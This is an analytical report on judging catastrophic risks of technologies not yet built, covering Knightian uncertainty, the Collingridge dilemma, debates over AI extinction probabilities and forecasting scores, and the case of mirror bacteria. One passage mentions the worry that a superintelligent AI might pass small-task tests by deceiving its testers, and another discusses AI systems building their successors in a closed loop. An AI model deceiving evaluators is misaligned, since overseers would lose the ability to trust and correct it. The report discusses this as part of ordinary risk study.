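# Judging and reducing the catastrophic risks of a technology that does not yet exist

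## The argument and the terms it uses

A catastrophic risk from a future technology is the chance that something not yet built will one day do harm on a very large scale. People often worry about such harm well before the technology exists. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) recalls in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that physicists planning more powerful particle accelerators sometimes feared the new energies would create a form of matter that would swallow the whole Earth, atom by atom. When such a fear arises, someone has to decide whether to act yet, by funding research, changing a design, writing a rule, or leaving the machine unbuilt.

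There is a short argument for doing none of these things yet. It has two premises.

1. If people cannot evaluate a risk, they cannot sensibly mitigate it.
2. People cannot evaluate the risks of a technology that nobody has built.

It follows that nobody can sensibly mitigate the risks of a technology before it exists. Evaluating a risk means judging how likely and how bad a harm is, on grounds good enough to guide a choice. Mitigation is any measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe, including research and preparation as well as bans and safety devices. This report calls line 1 the conditional premise and line 2 the evaluability premise.

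The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. They can still think the danger might be enormous, because the argument does not show that the risk is small. Once the technology exists and people can study it, the evaluability premise no longer applies, so the argument no longer supports waiting.

Someone who accepts both premises therefore waits until there is something to examine, while someone who rejects the evaluability premise tries to evaluate the risk early. The accelerator scare shows how early evaluation can work. Physicists needed no experience with the new machine to dismiss the scare, because particles from space with energies as high or higher already strike the Earth all the time.

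One can also reject the conditional premise and say that some measures make sense without an evaluation. Hansson gives the example of a factory where fire is estimated to be so improbable that sprinklers are not worth their cost. He thinks it may still be a good idea to install them, since the calculations may have left out causes of fire that nobody thought of. The mere possibility argument is similar but cruder, going straight from "it could happen" to a conclusion about what to do. One can also reject both premises.

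### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The two premises use "risk" in its everyday sense, meaning any harm that may or may not happen. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" only for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. When writers on technology borrow his definition, a risk that nobody can measure becomes a contradiction.

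One of Knight's examples of risk is the bursting of champagne bottles. A producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but experience shows that a nearly constant share of them will, so the producer counts the loss as a cost, like labour or materials. Fire insurance also turns a possible loss into a regular cost for people who own only one house, by pooling many houses. Knight's example of uncertainty is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. The manufacturer can estimate the outcome and say how confident he is in the estimate, but there is no group of similar cases to count, so Knight thought the figure was a probability only in form.

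Knight qualified his view in two ways. First, he did not think that any case is absolutely unique. With a loose enough idea of similarity, one could collect past factory extensions and count how many succeeded. Such a collection is a reference class, a set of past cases from which people estimate the probability of a new one. Part of the dispute over unbuilt technologies is whether any decent reference class exists for them. Second, he held that for a person facing one isolated decision, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person acts on a best estimate either way. This second point makes it harder to cite Knight in support of the conditional premise.

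A champagne producer can use a measured probability to spread losses over thousands of bottles. But Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that a nuclear war would not average out against good results elsewhere, even if every human decision followed the rule of maximising expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). So an exact probability for a catastrophe, if somebody had one, would be less useful than exact probabilities are in insurance.

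Deep uncertainty is a broader idea than Knight's. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define it as a state in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or the value of the possible outcomes. Ignorance or disagreement about any one of the three is enough. They applied the idea to sustainable development over a century, but it also fits smaller decisions. Suppose three siblings inherit a farm and consider planting an orchard that will stand for sixty years. They disagree about what drives the price of fruit, they have no odds for the weather in forty years, and one of them would rather let the land go wild, so better statistics would settle only part of the problem.

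None of these definitions quite separates an unknown probability from an unknown outcome. Hansson distinguishes them by contrasting a roulette table with a jungle that no human has entered. A gambler at a fair wheel can calculate the probability of every outcome. An explorer in the jungle knows about tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess the probability of an attack. The jungle probably also contains dangerous species that nobody has described, so the explorer cannot even list all the dangers.

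Luce and Raiffa's classic 1957 textbook definition of uncertainty assumed that the possible outcomes were known, and later writers had to broaden it to cover unknown outcomes. This matters in practice because someone who doesn't know a possible outcome, unlike someone who only lacks its probability, doesn't know which data to collect. Hansson asks his readers to imagine a genetically altered earthworm that would replace the common one, and to suppose that scientists have answered every specific worry about it. He thinks it would still not be irrational to refuse the new worm, because it might have bad effects nobody has thought of.

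He thinks new technologies belong in the jungle. He calls the habit of treating them as roulette the "tuxedo syndrome", and he objects that it gives analysts and the people they advise an illusion of control.

### How much "evaluate" demands

In its strictest sense, "evaluate" means to find a probability from observed frequencies. For example, accident statistics can show how often the airbag in a certain car fails. Those statistics apply to a new model only if the design has hardly changed. In this sense, the evaluability premise is close to a truism, since there are no accident statistics for a technology that nobody has built.

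If "evaluate" means "measure a frequency", the conditional premise also rules out much of ordinary safety engineering. Hansson noted in 2005 that most types of nuclear reactor in use had never had a serious accident, so there were no frequencies to observe there either. Yet engineers fit redundant safety barriers and make contingency plans, and hardly anybody calls this foolish.

An expert's estimate is less demanding. The number comes from judgement, and its usefulness depends on how far people should trust the expert. Hansson imagines a panel that puts the chance of a therapeutic micro-organism turning virulent at 1 in 100 million. For the officials who receive the report, the main question may be whether the panel is right rather than whether a risk of that size is acceptable. Some methods also report a pair of numbers, belief and plausibility, instead of a single probability.

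People can often decide whether to take a measure without putting a number on the probability of a catastrophe. It may be enough to know whether that probability is above or below the decision threshold, the point past which the measure is worth its cost. A cheap measure has a low threshold, so a rough judgement may be enough to show that the probability exceeds it.

Analysts may be able to say how a system could fail without being able to say how likely the failure is. Suppose an accident happens only if two safety valves fail, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a given year. The chance that both fail that year is 1 in 250,000 if the failures are independent, but poor maintenance or extreme heat could disable both valves at once. Nobody can trace every such link. Hansson concludes that these calculations cannot determine the total risk but are an efficient way to find a system's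 weak points, which engineers can fix without knowing the total.

The lowest level is the bare statement that something may happen. Hansson argues that even this is sometimes adequate, because people cannot keep a precise probability in mind for everything. He adds that how much certainty people require should depend on what is at stake. For example, a man who has checked a revolver may say he knows it is empty, but still object when somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. Hansson likewise argues that evidence too weak for a scientific textbook can be strong enough to justify changing how industry uses a suspect chemical.

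The argument must use the same one of these meanings in both premises, and its strength depends on which one. If the standard is observed frequencies, the evaluability premise is safe but the conditional premise looks false. The conditional premise is much easier to believe if the standard is bare possibility, because it is hard to design a measure against a harm that nobody can describe (though the earthworm is a counterexample). But the evaluability premise then fails for any technology whose dangers people can already imagine. The argument is interesting only if it uses a standard between these two, which its defender has to specify.

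### The Collingridge dilemma

Anyone who decides to wait also has to consider how the technology may change in the meantime. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It combines an information problem with a power problem. While a technology is young and easy to change, people know too little about its harmful effects. By the time those effects are clear, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive.

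Collingridge's example is the motor car, as Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the polluted air or the lead in petrol. Later the harms were obvious, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. The information problem should be worse for a technology that nobody has built, since cars were already in use in 1908.

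Collingridge started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms: people must know that the harm exists or is coming, and they must be able to change the technology to avoid it. He comes very close to the conditional premise because he makes knowledge a condition of control. His statements on the evaluability premise vary in strength. One, which appears in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), is unqualified: the social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology". The better-known wording of the dilemma is that people cannot know enough about the harm "to warrant controlling its development". This claim is weaker and probably more defensible, because it allows for partial knowledge and lets the amount of knowledge required depend on the measure proposed.

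Rather than waiting, Collingridge advised people to make "corrigible" decisions, meaning those where a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to correct. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, highlight other parts of his answer, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. They also complain that the literature on responsible innovation constantly cites the dilemma but seldom engages with the rest of his work. Collingridge kept the evaluability premise but gave up the conditional premise, since he thought sensible control was possible without prediction.

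Croy doubts that Collingridge can recommend flexibility while denying that we can foresee a technology's consequences. Flexibility costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee that cars would pollute the air, nobody could have worked out what monitoring the pollution would cost or whether it would be worth the money. Croy's answer is that prediction is a matter of degree, since a person thinking about the electric car in 1990 could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car. This is a good objection to the claim that mitigation needs no foresight, but it does not show that mitigation needs a probability. Catastrophes raise a different problem for Collingridge, because his method relies on errors being small and on somebody surviving to correct them.

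### Müller on the risks of AI

The philosopher Vincent Müller (2014) raised the same difficulty in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his editorial to a collection of papers from an Oxford conference. He asked whether rigorous work was possible on the risks of something so little known. Nearly all AI research at the time concerned specialised systems, which gave little indication of what a general AI might be like. The safety proposals he had seen (make the system friendly, confine it, or trust it to be good) mostly assumed an agent with goals, but he could conceive of a superintelligence with no goals at all. A superintelligence might also be so far beyond human intelligence that people could not understand it however much they learned. He therefore could not list the possible outcomes or estimate their odds, and he worried that the whole field might look like "theological speculation".

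Müller still favoured continuing the research because the stakes were so high. If a plane had a 3% chance of crashing, that would be reason enough to get off, and he thought a similar chance of human extinction was quite enough to justify research. The 3% illustrates the reasoning and is not an estimate of the danger from AI. Müller did cite a survey in which experts put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050 at more than half, but that is the probability that the technology arrives, not that it does catastrophic harm. He argued that even a low probability of disaster justified a cheap measure, and he judged that the danger was not negligible. Whether that counts as an evaluation depends, again, on how strictly the word is defined.

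The 2014 editorial ended with the view that cautious progress is "better than nothing". Müller (2016) reworked the text for the book *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, where he kept the doubt about rigour but described cautious progress as better than "rushing headlong into the dark". A defender of waiting could fairly reply that waiting is not rushing, but only if the people building the technology wait as well.

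## The view that such risks cannot be evaluated

Others had worried before Müller that work on future technology might be mere speculation. In the 2000s, ethicists writing about nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) were discussing machines that read thoughts, molecular factories that make everything abundant, and people who never age. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected to the whole discussion in *If and Then*, because he thought enthusiasts and critics both made the mistake of treating these things as if they were coming.

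### How an "if" turns into a fact

A typical sentence in that literature begins with a possible technology and ends with a problem that needs attention now. For instance, if molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years, society has to prepare for an age of global abundance. Nordmann points out that the first half describes something improbable, yet by the second half the writer treats it as inevitable. He calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

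His clearest example is about ageing. If people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. In the foreshortened version, anybody who doubts the research is already complicit in murder, however small its chance of success.

Extrapolating from a trend sometimes leads people to treat a hypothetical technology as an expected one. Nordmann quotes draft minutes from a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and according to the minutes, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replies that 40 bits is about five letters, and that no existing trend leads from spelling by concentration to transmitting thoughts. He also complains that people confuse what the laws of nature allow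 with what engineers can build.

Nordmann found the same fault in an early argument about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could turn out false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann takes him to mean that if we can't be sure something is impossible, we have reason enough to take it seriously, which would be a mere possibility argument. I think this is only partly fair to Bostrom, who asked people to consider the possibility and was right that leaving out human-level AI is also an assumption.

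Nordmann also thinks that ethical concern is scarce, so concern about remote futures takes away from concern about present problems. One of his examples is deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes to change a patient's movement or mood at the flick of a switch. It already works, and it raises the prospect of people being controlled remotely, but mind-reading machines get more attention. He doesn't measure how much concern is diverted, and a dramatic fear might also draw people into a field they would otherwise have ignored.

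He does accept some concern about the future. With global warming, he says, people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, without assuming any new capability or scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. He worries that his critique might also rule out other reasonable extrapolations. He therefore proposes examining currently funded research and questioning the visions behind it, without ranking scenarios by plausibility.

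This is a good objection to people who skip the evaluation, but it does not show that evaluation is impossible. A forecaster who gives the "if" a 5% chance is not treating it as certain. Someone who claims that such risks cannot be evaluated still has to show that there are no good grounds for the 5%.

### No reference class and no theory

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that existing estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity are too poorly grounded for governments to use. This claim is narrower than the view that such risks cannot be evaluated. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they do not object to such forecasts as an academic activity or as a help to private companies.

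They point out that stating a probability does not make it credible. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everybody would ask for the evidence. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement.

Car insurers can estimate risk well from past accidents among similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers they count as similar. In geopolitics, it is harder to choose which past cases to use. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer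 that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

They concede that this is a matter of degree, as Knight did when he said that no case is absolutely unique. But they give no cut-off beyond which a reference class becomes worthless, and there may not be one that suits every decision. Suppose estimates from the candidate classes ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. That range would be useless for pricing insurance, but it would justify a measure that is worth taking even at a risk of 1 in a million.

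A theory can produce a probability without any past cases. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the suspect is looking for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and the only thing he doesn't know is which bust.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example outside fiction is asteroid impact, where scientists estimate the risk by combining theory with observation. Nobody has directly observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy, then extrapolate to large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the skies for a long time and ruin agriculture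 worldwide.

The nearest equivalent for AI is much weaker. Some researchers estimate how much computation a human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain and making further assumptions about the brain. Even if they are right, they have only estimated what it takes to build the machine, not whether people would keep control of it.

The asteroid example shows that an unprecedented event can have a well-grounded probability if a stable law connects it to cases people have seen. Some unbuilt technologies meet this condition. The particle accelerator did, because collisions at higher energies already occurred in nature. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports the evaluability premise only for unbuilt technologies whose danger depends on designs nobody has chosen yet and on how companies and governments will behave.

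A reader who commented on the 2024 essay added that astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact without considering human action, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. With AI there is no obvious baseline without mitigation, because making a system do what people want is also part of making a product they will buy. An estimate of the risk from AI therefore already includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent the harm.

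Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a high estimate among the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one among the expert forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the participants' reasons and found speculation that anybody might produce. One idea was that an AI would accidentally kill everybody by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They say that training in forecasting helps people combine evidence, but can't help much when there is so little of it.

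People who hold this view also argue that a careful forecaster must allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and that since no model can supply that chance, the final number is always a guess. But the same argument would discredit models of asteroid impacts, which could also be wrong, and nobody concludes that their output is worthless.

### What an ungrounded number is good for

People who work on forecasting platforms defend giving probabilities even for unprecedented events. They argue that everyone makes claims about the future anyway, and that two people who both call a risk "negligible" may mean very different things. Giving numbers at least makes the disagreement visible, and it lets others see how opinion changes as news arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the pooled forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022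 and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February.

People can also use numbers to work out how far to change their minds. Suppose Ada puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and Ben puts it at 1 in a million. They agree that a certain kind of cyberattack would be 80 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If the attack happens, Ada should raise her estimate to about 90%, and Ben should raise his to about 1 in 12,500. Both have then updated correctly on the same evidence, but their estimates are still far apart because neither had good grounds for the starting figure.

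So the defence is right that probabilities help a person think and help two people argue. But it doesn't give a third person a reason to believe Ada, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for. The Ukraine forecast doesn't give one either, since there have been many invasions and that question was settled within months.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that Ada's record of usually being right about other things is not enough reason to believe her. They say that skill at predicting elections would not make anyone believe a forecaster who announced an alien landing. They also have a mathematical argument that no one can tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks.

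The two usual ways of scoring forecasts are the log score and the Brier score. For both, scores closer to zero are better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If she gave rain an 80% chance, she gets ln 0.8, or about −0.22, if it rains and ln 0.2, or about −1.61, if it stays dry. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The same forecast gets 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't.

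Suppose two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% for anything less likely than that. F is therefore the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts are needed for a 95% chance that F's score is better than G's.

The floor, ε, is 0.01. The two differ only on events less likely than ε, which make up 1% of all events, and even there they differ by very little. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is of the order of ε² under the log score and ε³ under the Brier score. Luck affects the scores far more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). For this to be smaller than F's advantage, N must be of the order of 1/ε⁴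 (100 million forecasts) for the log score and 1/ε⁶ (1 trillion) for the Brier score.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. F might get a harder set, and it takes a very large number of forecasts to average that out. If both forecast the same events, as people in a tournament do, their scores are identical on 99% of them, so luck on those events doesn't affect the comparison.

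The following calculation for that case is this report's own. The relevant quantity is now the difference between the two scores on each event. For small ε, it has these averages and variances:

| Score | F's average advantage | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Log | ε²/4 | ε²/4 |
| Brier | ε³/3 | ε⁴/3 |

For a 95% chance that F scores better, the average advantage must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero. That requires N = 1.645² × variance ÷ advantage². N is about 10.8/ε² for the log score and 8.1/ε² for the Brier score, or roughly 108,000 and 81,000 forecasts, both close to 100,000.

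A simple count gives the same picture. Among 100,000 forecasts, about 1,000 concern events with a true probability below 1%. If G were right, about ten of these events would happen. F expects five, and on average five do. A much shorter record would not reliably separate five from ten. (With counts this small, the formula is only good for the order of magnitude.)

So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty by a factor of about a thousand under the log score and ten million under the Brier score. Their practical conclusion mostly holds, because 100,000 forecasts is still far more than anyone's record of rare disasters contains.

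Larger exaggerations are easier to catch, though. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is 1 in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of that would be only about 5%. An insurer could run this test on rare industrial accidents. Nobody can run it on extinctions, and testing someone on 300 other events would help only if skill at judging them carried over to AI. The main obstacle is the lack of comparable cases, and the scoring argument adds less to it than the argument's enormous numbers make it seem.

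Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty under the log score, so an unsure forecaster is better off giving a higher estimate. More exactly, they explain in a footnote, forecasters can expect the best score by reporting the mean of the values they consider possible, which may be well above the median. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, the median is 0.01% and the mean is about 0.34%. But reporting the mean is hardly a bias, because the mean is the right figure for someone deciding whether to pay for protection.

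Narayanan and Kapoor's points about selection bias are more convincing. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they find those reasons less persuasive and think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom.

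### What a state owes the people it restricts

That burden comes from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a forecast therefore owes people an explanation, which has to come from the forecaster, whereas someone who gives odds on a horse race owes none. The duty is heavier when a policy requires large sacrifices, and more from some people than from others. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies and users who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative future risk, and an expert's estimate of 10% would not be much of a reason to make them do so.

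The public sometimes gets little explanation for estimates of catastrophic risk. In 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about extinction, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) describes how the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called this "not unreasonable" on British television, and how the presenter replied only with a stunned "Wow". The article complains that hardly anyone asked where such claims came from.

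The principle is strongest against bans and licences. It is much weaker against a research grant, which costs taxpayers a little and forbids nothing. It also assumes that having no rule is the neutral starting point. People who never agreed to bear a developer's risks may dispute that. They could ask for a justification too, and hearing that nobody can calculate the danger would not reassure them.

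Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, and recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to the original argument's evaluability premise for extinction by AI, but reject its conditional premise.

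### The argument since 2024

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They repeat their doubts about numerical estimates of AI risk, arguing that there is neither a useful reference class nor a precise model to base them on. They also argue that nobody can reliably measure the benefits that a restriction would destroy, and that some restrictions might make a catastrophe more likely.

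In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also call a risk "speculative" if people do not know whether it is really zero, and research or observation could tell them. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a chance of about 2% of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was going to either hit or miss, and more measurements settled which. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, further observation probably won't settle it, so that risk is not speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, as speculative.

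This is in tension with the 2024 argument, which used asteroids as the model of a well-grounded estimate. The 2% estimate for YR4 was both speculative and well grounded, and it was a good reason to keep measuring. So a risk can be speculative in this sense without being small or having an arbitrary probability. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project rejects the idea that one can separate out such a category and then give it low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, which would be pointless if evaluation were impossible in principle.

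Narayanan and Kapoor also evaluate misalignment themselves. In the usual thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They find this implausible, because a system that took instructions so literally would fail in small tasks long before anyone gave it important ones. Whether or not this is right, it is an argument about how likely the harm is. People who fear superintelligence have a more sophisticated worry, that such a system might pass tests on small tasks by deceiving its testers. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, and they expect advances in AI to help detect it.

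In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. By 2026 they were writing less about whether anyone can estimate the risk and more about how intrusive a measure is. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify keeping some products off the market. They argue that a measure needs a stronger case the more "extraordinary" it is, meaning the more it restricts activity because of harms that have not happened yet, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government.

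Narayanan and Kapoor support this with cases where governments went too far, or nearly did. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet. The government also restricted the export of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. These cases show that fear of a new technology can produce bad rules, but they are selected examples. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that controls on nuclear weapons have been at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons need enriched uranium. They think controls on AI could gain only a few months, because AI has no comparable bottleneck.

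This sliding scale is more moderate than the 2024 essay, which called on governments to reject restrictions on AI development. Narayanan has since said that he would consider regulating one development before it happens, namely AI systems building their successors in a closed loop. He expects people to remain necessary for work that is hard to specify, and he thinks this helps to keep them in control, but a closed loop could remove that protection. He calls it a more important and tractable target for regulation than thresholds of computing power. He saw no sign of an approaching intelligence explosion in a chart Anthropic had published of how much of its own AI research its models carry out, which showed the highest level of automation still at 0%. He gives no probability for a closed loop and relies on an account of how control could fail, which is still a judgement about a system nobody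 has built. The subject would also pass Nordmann's test, because companies are already paying for research on automating AI research.

### The number inside the decision

The last reply to the sceptics is that a government that refuses to state a probability must still decide whether to act. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster. A government that cares only about expected costs and benefits should buy it if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 1,000. If it declines, it is acting as though the chance were no higher than that.

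Sceptics also imply estimates in their ordinary language. The AI expert Jerry Kaplan, interviewed in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, compares extinction by AI to an alien landing, which nobody worries about because the probability "appears to be fairly low". Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own limit for optimism at around 0.015%. In *AI as Normal Technology* they say they have not tried to quantify probabilities, but they describe the future they expect as the "median outcome", which makes sense only if they have some spread of probabilities in mind.

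The reply shows that sceptics have beliefs about the risk, which they would probably admit, but not that those beliefs are any better grounded than the forecasters' numbers. The figure inferred from a decision may not even be a belief. If the price of the safeguard falls to $500 million and the government still declines it, the implied limit drops to 1 in 2,000, although nobody has learned anything about the disaster.

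Narayanan and Kapoor can also say that a government may refuse a ban for reasons other than its expected consequences. They think a government has no right to impose a ban on such weak grounds, and refusing one for that reason does not imply any particular probability. But they cannot give this answer when a measure restricts nobody. They want governments to spend more on research into AI risks, and someone will have to decide how much.

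## The view that early evaluation is possible

Knowing roughly how serious a danger is makes it easier to decide how much to spend on it. People who think they can estimate this early can use established science to work out the limits of what the technology could do under any design, so they don't need to predict its finished form. They can also split the feared event into steps and judge each one separately, because people may already be able to study some of them. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has built, are probably the best example from biology.

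### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. This handedness is called chirality. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite handedness. Evolution cannot produce a mirror bacterium from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but it might be possible to make one in a laboratory.

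In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues say that most of them were sceptical of the danger at first, and that some had hoped to build such an organism themselves. The immunologists, ecologists and synthetic biologists in the group could reason about an organism that does not exist because chemistry works the same way when every molecule is mirrored. Given suitable food, a mirror bacterium would be exactly as robust as the ordinary strain it copied. Only its interactions with ordinary life would differ, and the accompanying 299-page *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* is largely about those interactions.

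Several things would have to happen before a mirror bacterium could cause a catastrophe, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

Building mirror life would be harder than anything biological engineers have done so far. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long strands of mirror DNA, and other groups are learning to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Once they succeed, the same method should work with mirror parts. Kate Adamala told Scientific American that she could list everything that still has to happen (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). The timing is much less certain. The *Science* paper gives at least a decade, a Think Global Health article by two of the same scientists gives 10 to 30 years, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50.

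The bacterium would then have to survive outside the laboratory. Much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat would have the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients have no handedness, and many bacteria, including *E. coli*, grow well on these alone, as their mirror versions would. Such nutrients are common enough in nature, and inside animals, to feed ordinary bacteria. This part of the argument relies almost entirely on known microbiology.

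A mirror bacterium would next have to get past the immune system, which recognises microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to trigger a response, and that they do not reliably provoke antibodies. Adamala and colleagues infer that a whole mirror bacterium would probably evade many human, animal and plant defences. The inference is reasonable, but the experiments used single molecules, and nobody has tested an immune system against a complete mirror cell. Biologists also know less about the immune systems of plants and invertebrates than about those of vertebrates.

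Bacteria constantly slip through the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply and kill the host. They would need no special adaptation to humans or any other species, so they might infect an unusually wide range of hosts.

The ecological step involves the most guesswork. Mirror bacteria would be safe from the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and perhaps from many of the microbes that eat them, but they would be worse at finding food. It is an open question which effect would be stronger, and the answer may differ from one soil or sea to another.

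The wording of the *Science* paper follows these differences fairly closely. Mirror bacteria "would" resist viruses, would "likely" evade immune defences, and "may" escape predators. The authors "cannot rule out" a scenario in which mirror bacteria spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

The paper gives a mechanism for every step, so a critic can look for the step that fails. This makes it more than a mere possibility argument, despite how that last phrase sounds.

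### Testing the parts without building the whole

The immune step has drawn a lot of this attention. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) noted that some defences are less sensitive to handedness, including certain antimicrobial peptides and part of the complement system, a set of blood proteins that attack microbes. It is uncertain whether the cells that swallow bacteria could take in and kill a mirror bacterium. Kamat (2025), in *Mirror Image Biology*, slides for a US National Academies workshop, suggested that defences which do not depend on handedness would still work but might be slower. Nobody knows how much slower they would be, and the delay could make the difference between a mild infection and a fatal one. A speaker in AAI's *Innate immune responses to mirror molecules* (2026) listed similar defences that might still work and called their effectiveness uncertain.

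Researchers can settle some of these questions safely. In *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, Kleinman and colleagues studied whether existing antibiotics would kill mirror bacteria. They had no mirror bacteria, so they tested mirror images of four approved antibiotics on ordinary bacteria. This should give the same result as testing the real drugs on mirror bacteria, because chemistry works the same way when every molecule is mirrored. The mirror drugs had little or no effect, which suggests that the real ones would fail against mirror bacteria.

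Vaccines look slightly more hopeful. At the meeting recorded in AAI's *Beyond the immune system countermeasures for mirror life*, a speaker described preliminary work in which mice made antibodies against mirror protein fragments attached to a natural carrier protein. Nobody has shown that such antibodies would protect the mice. The panel also discussed how to continue this research without helping anyone build a mirror organism.

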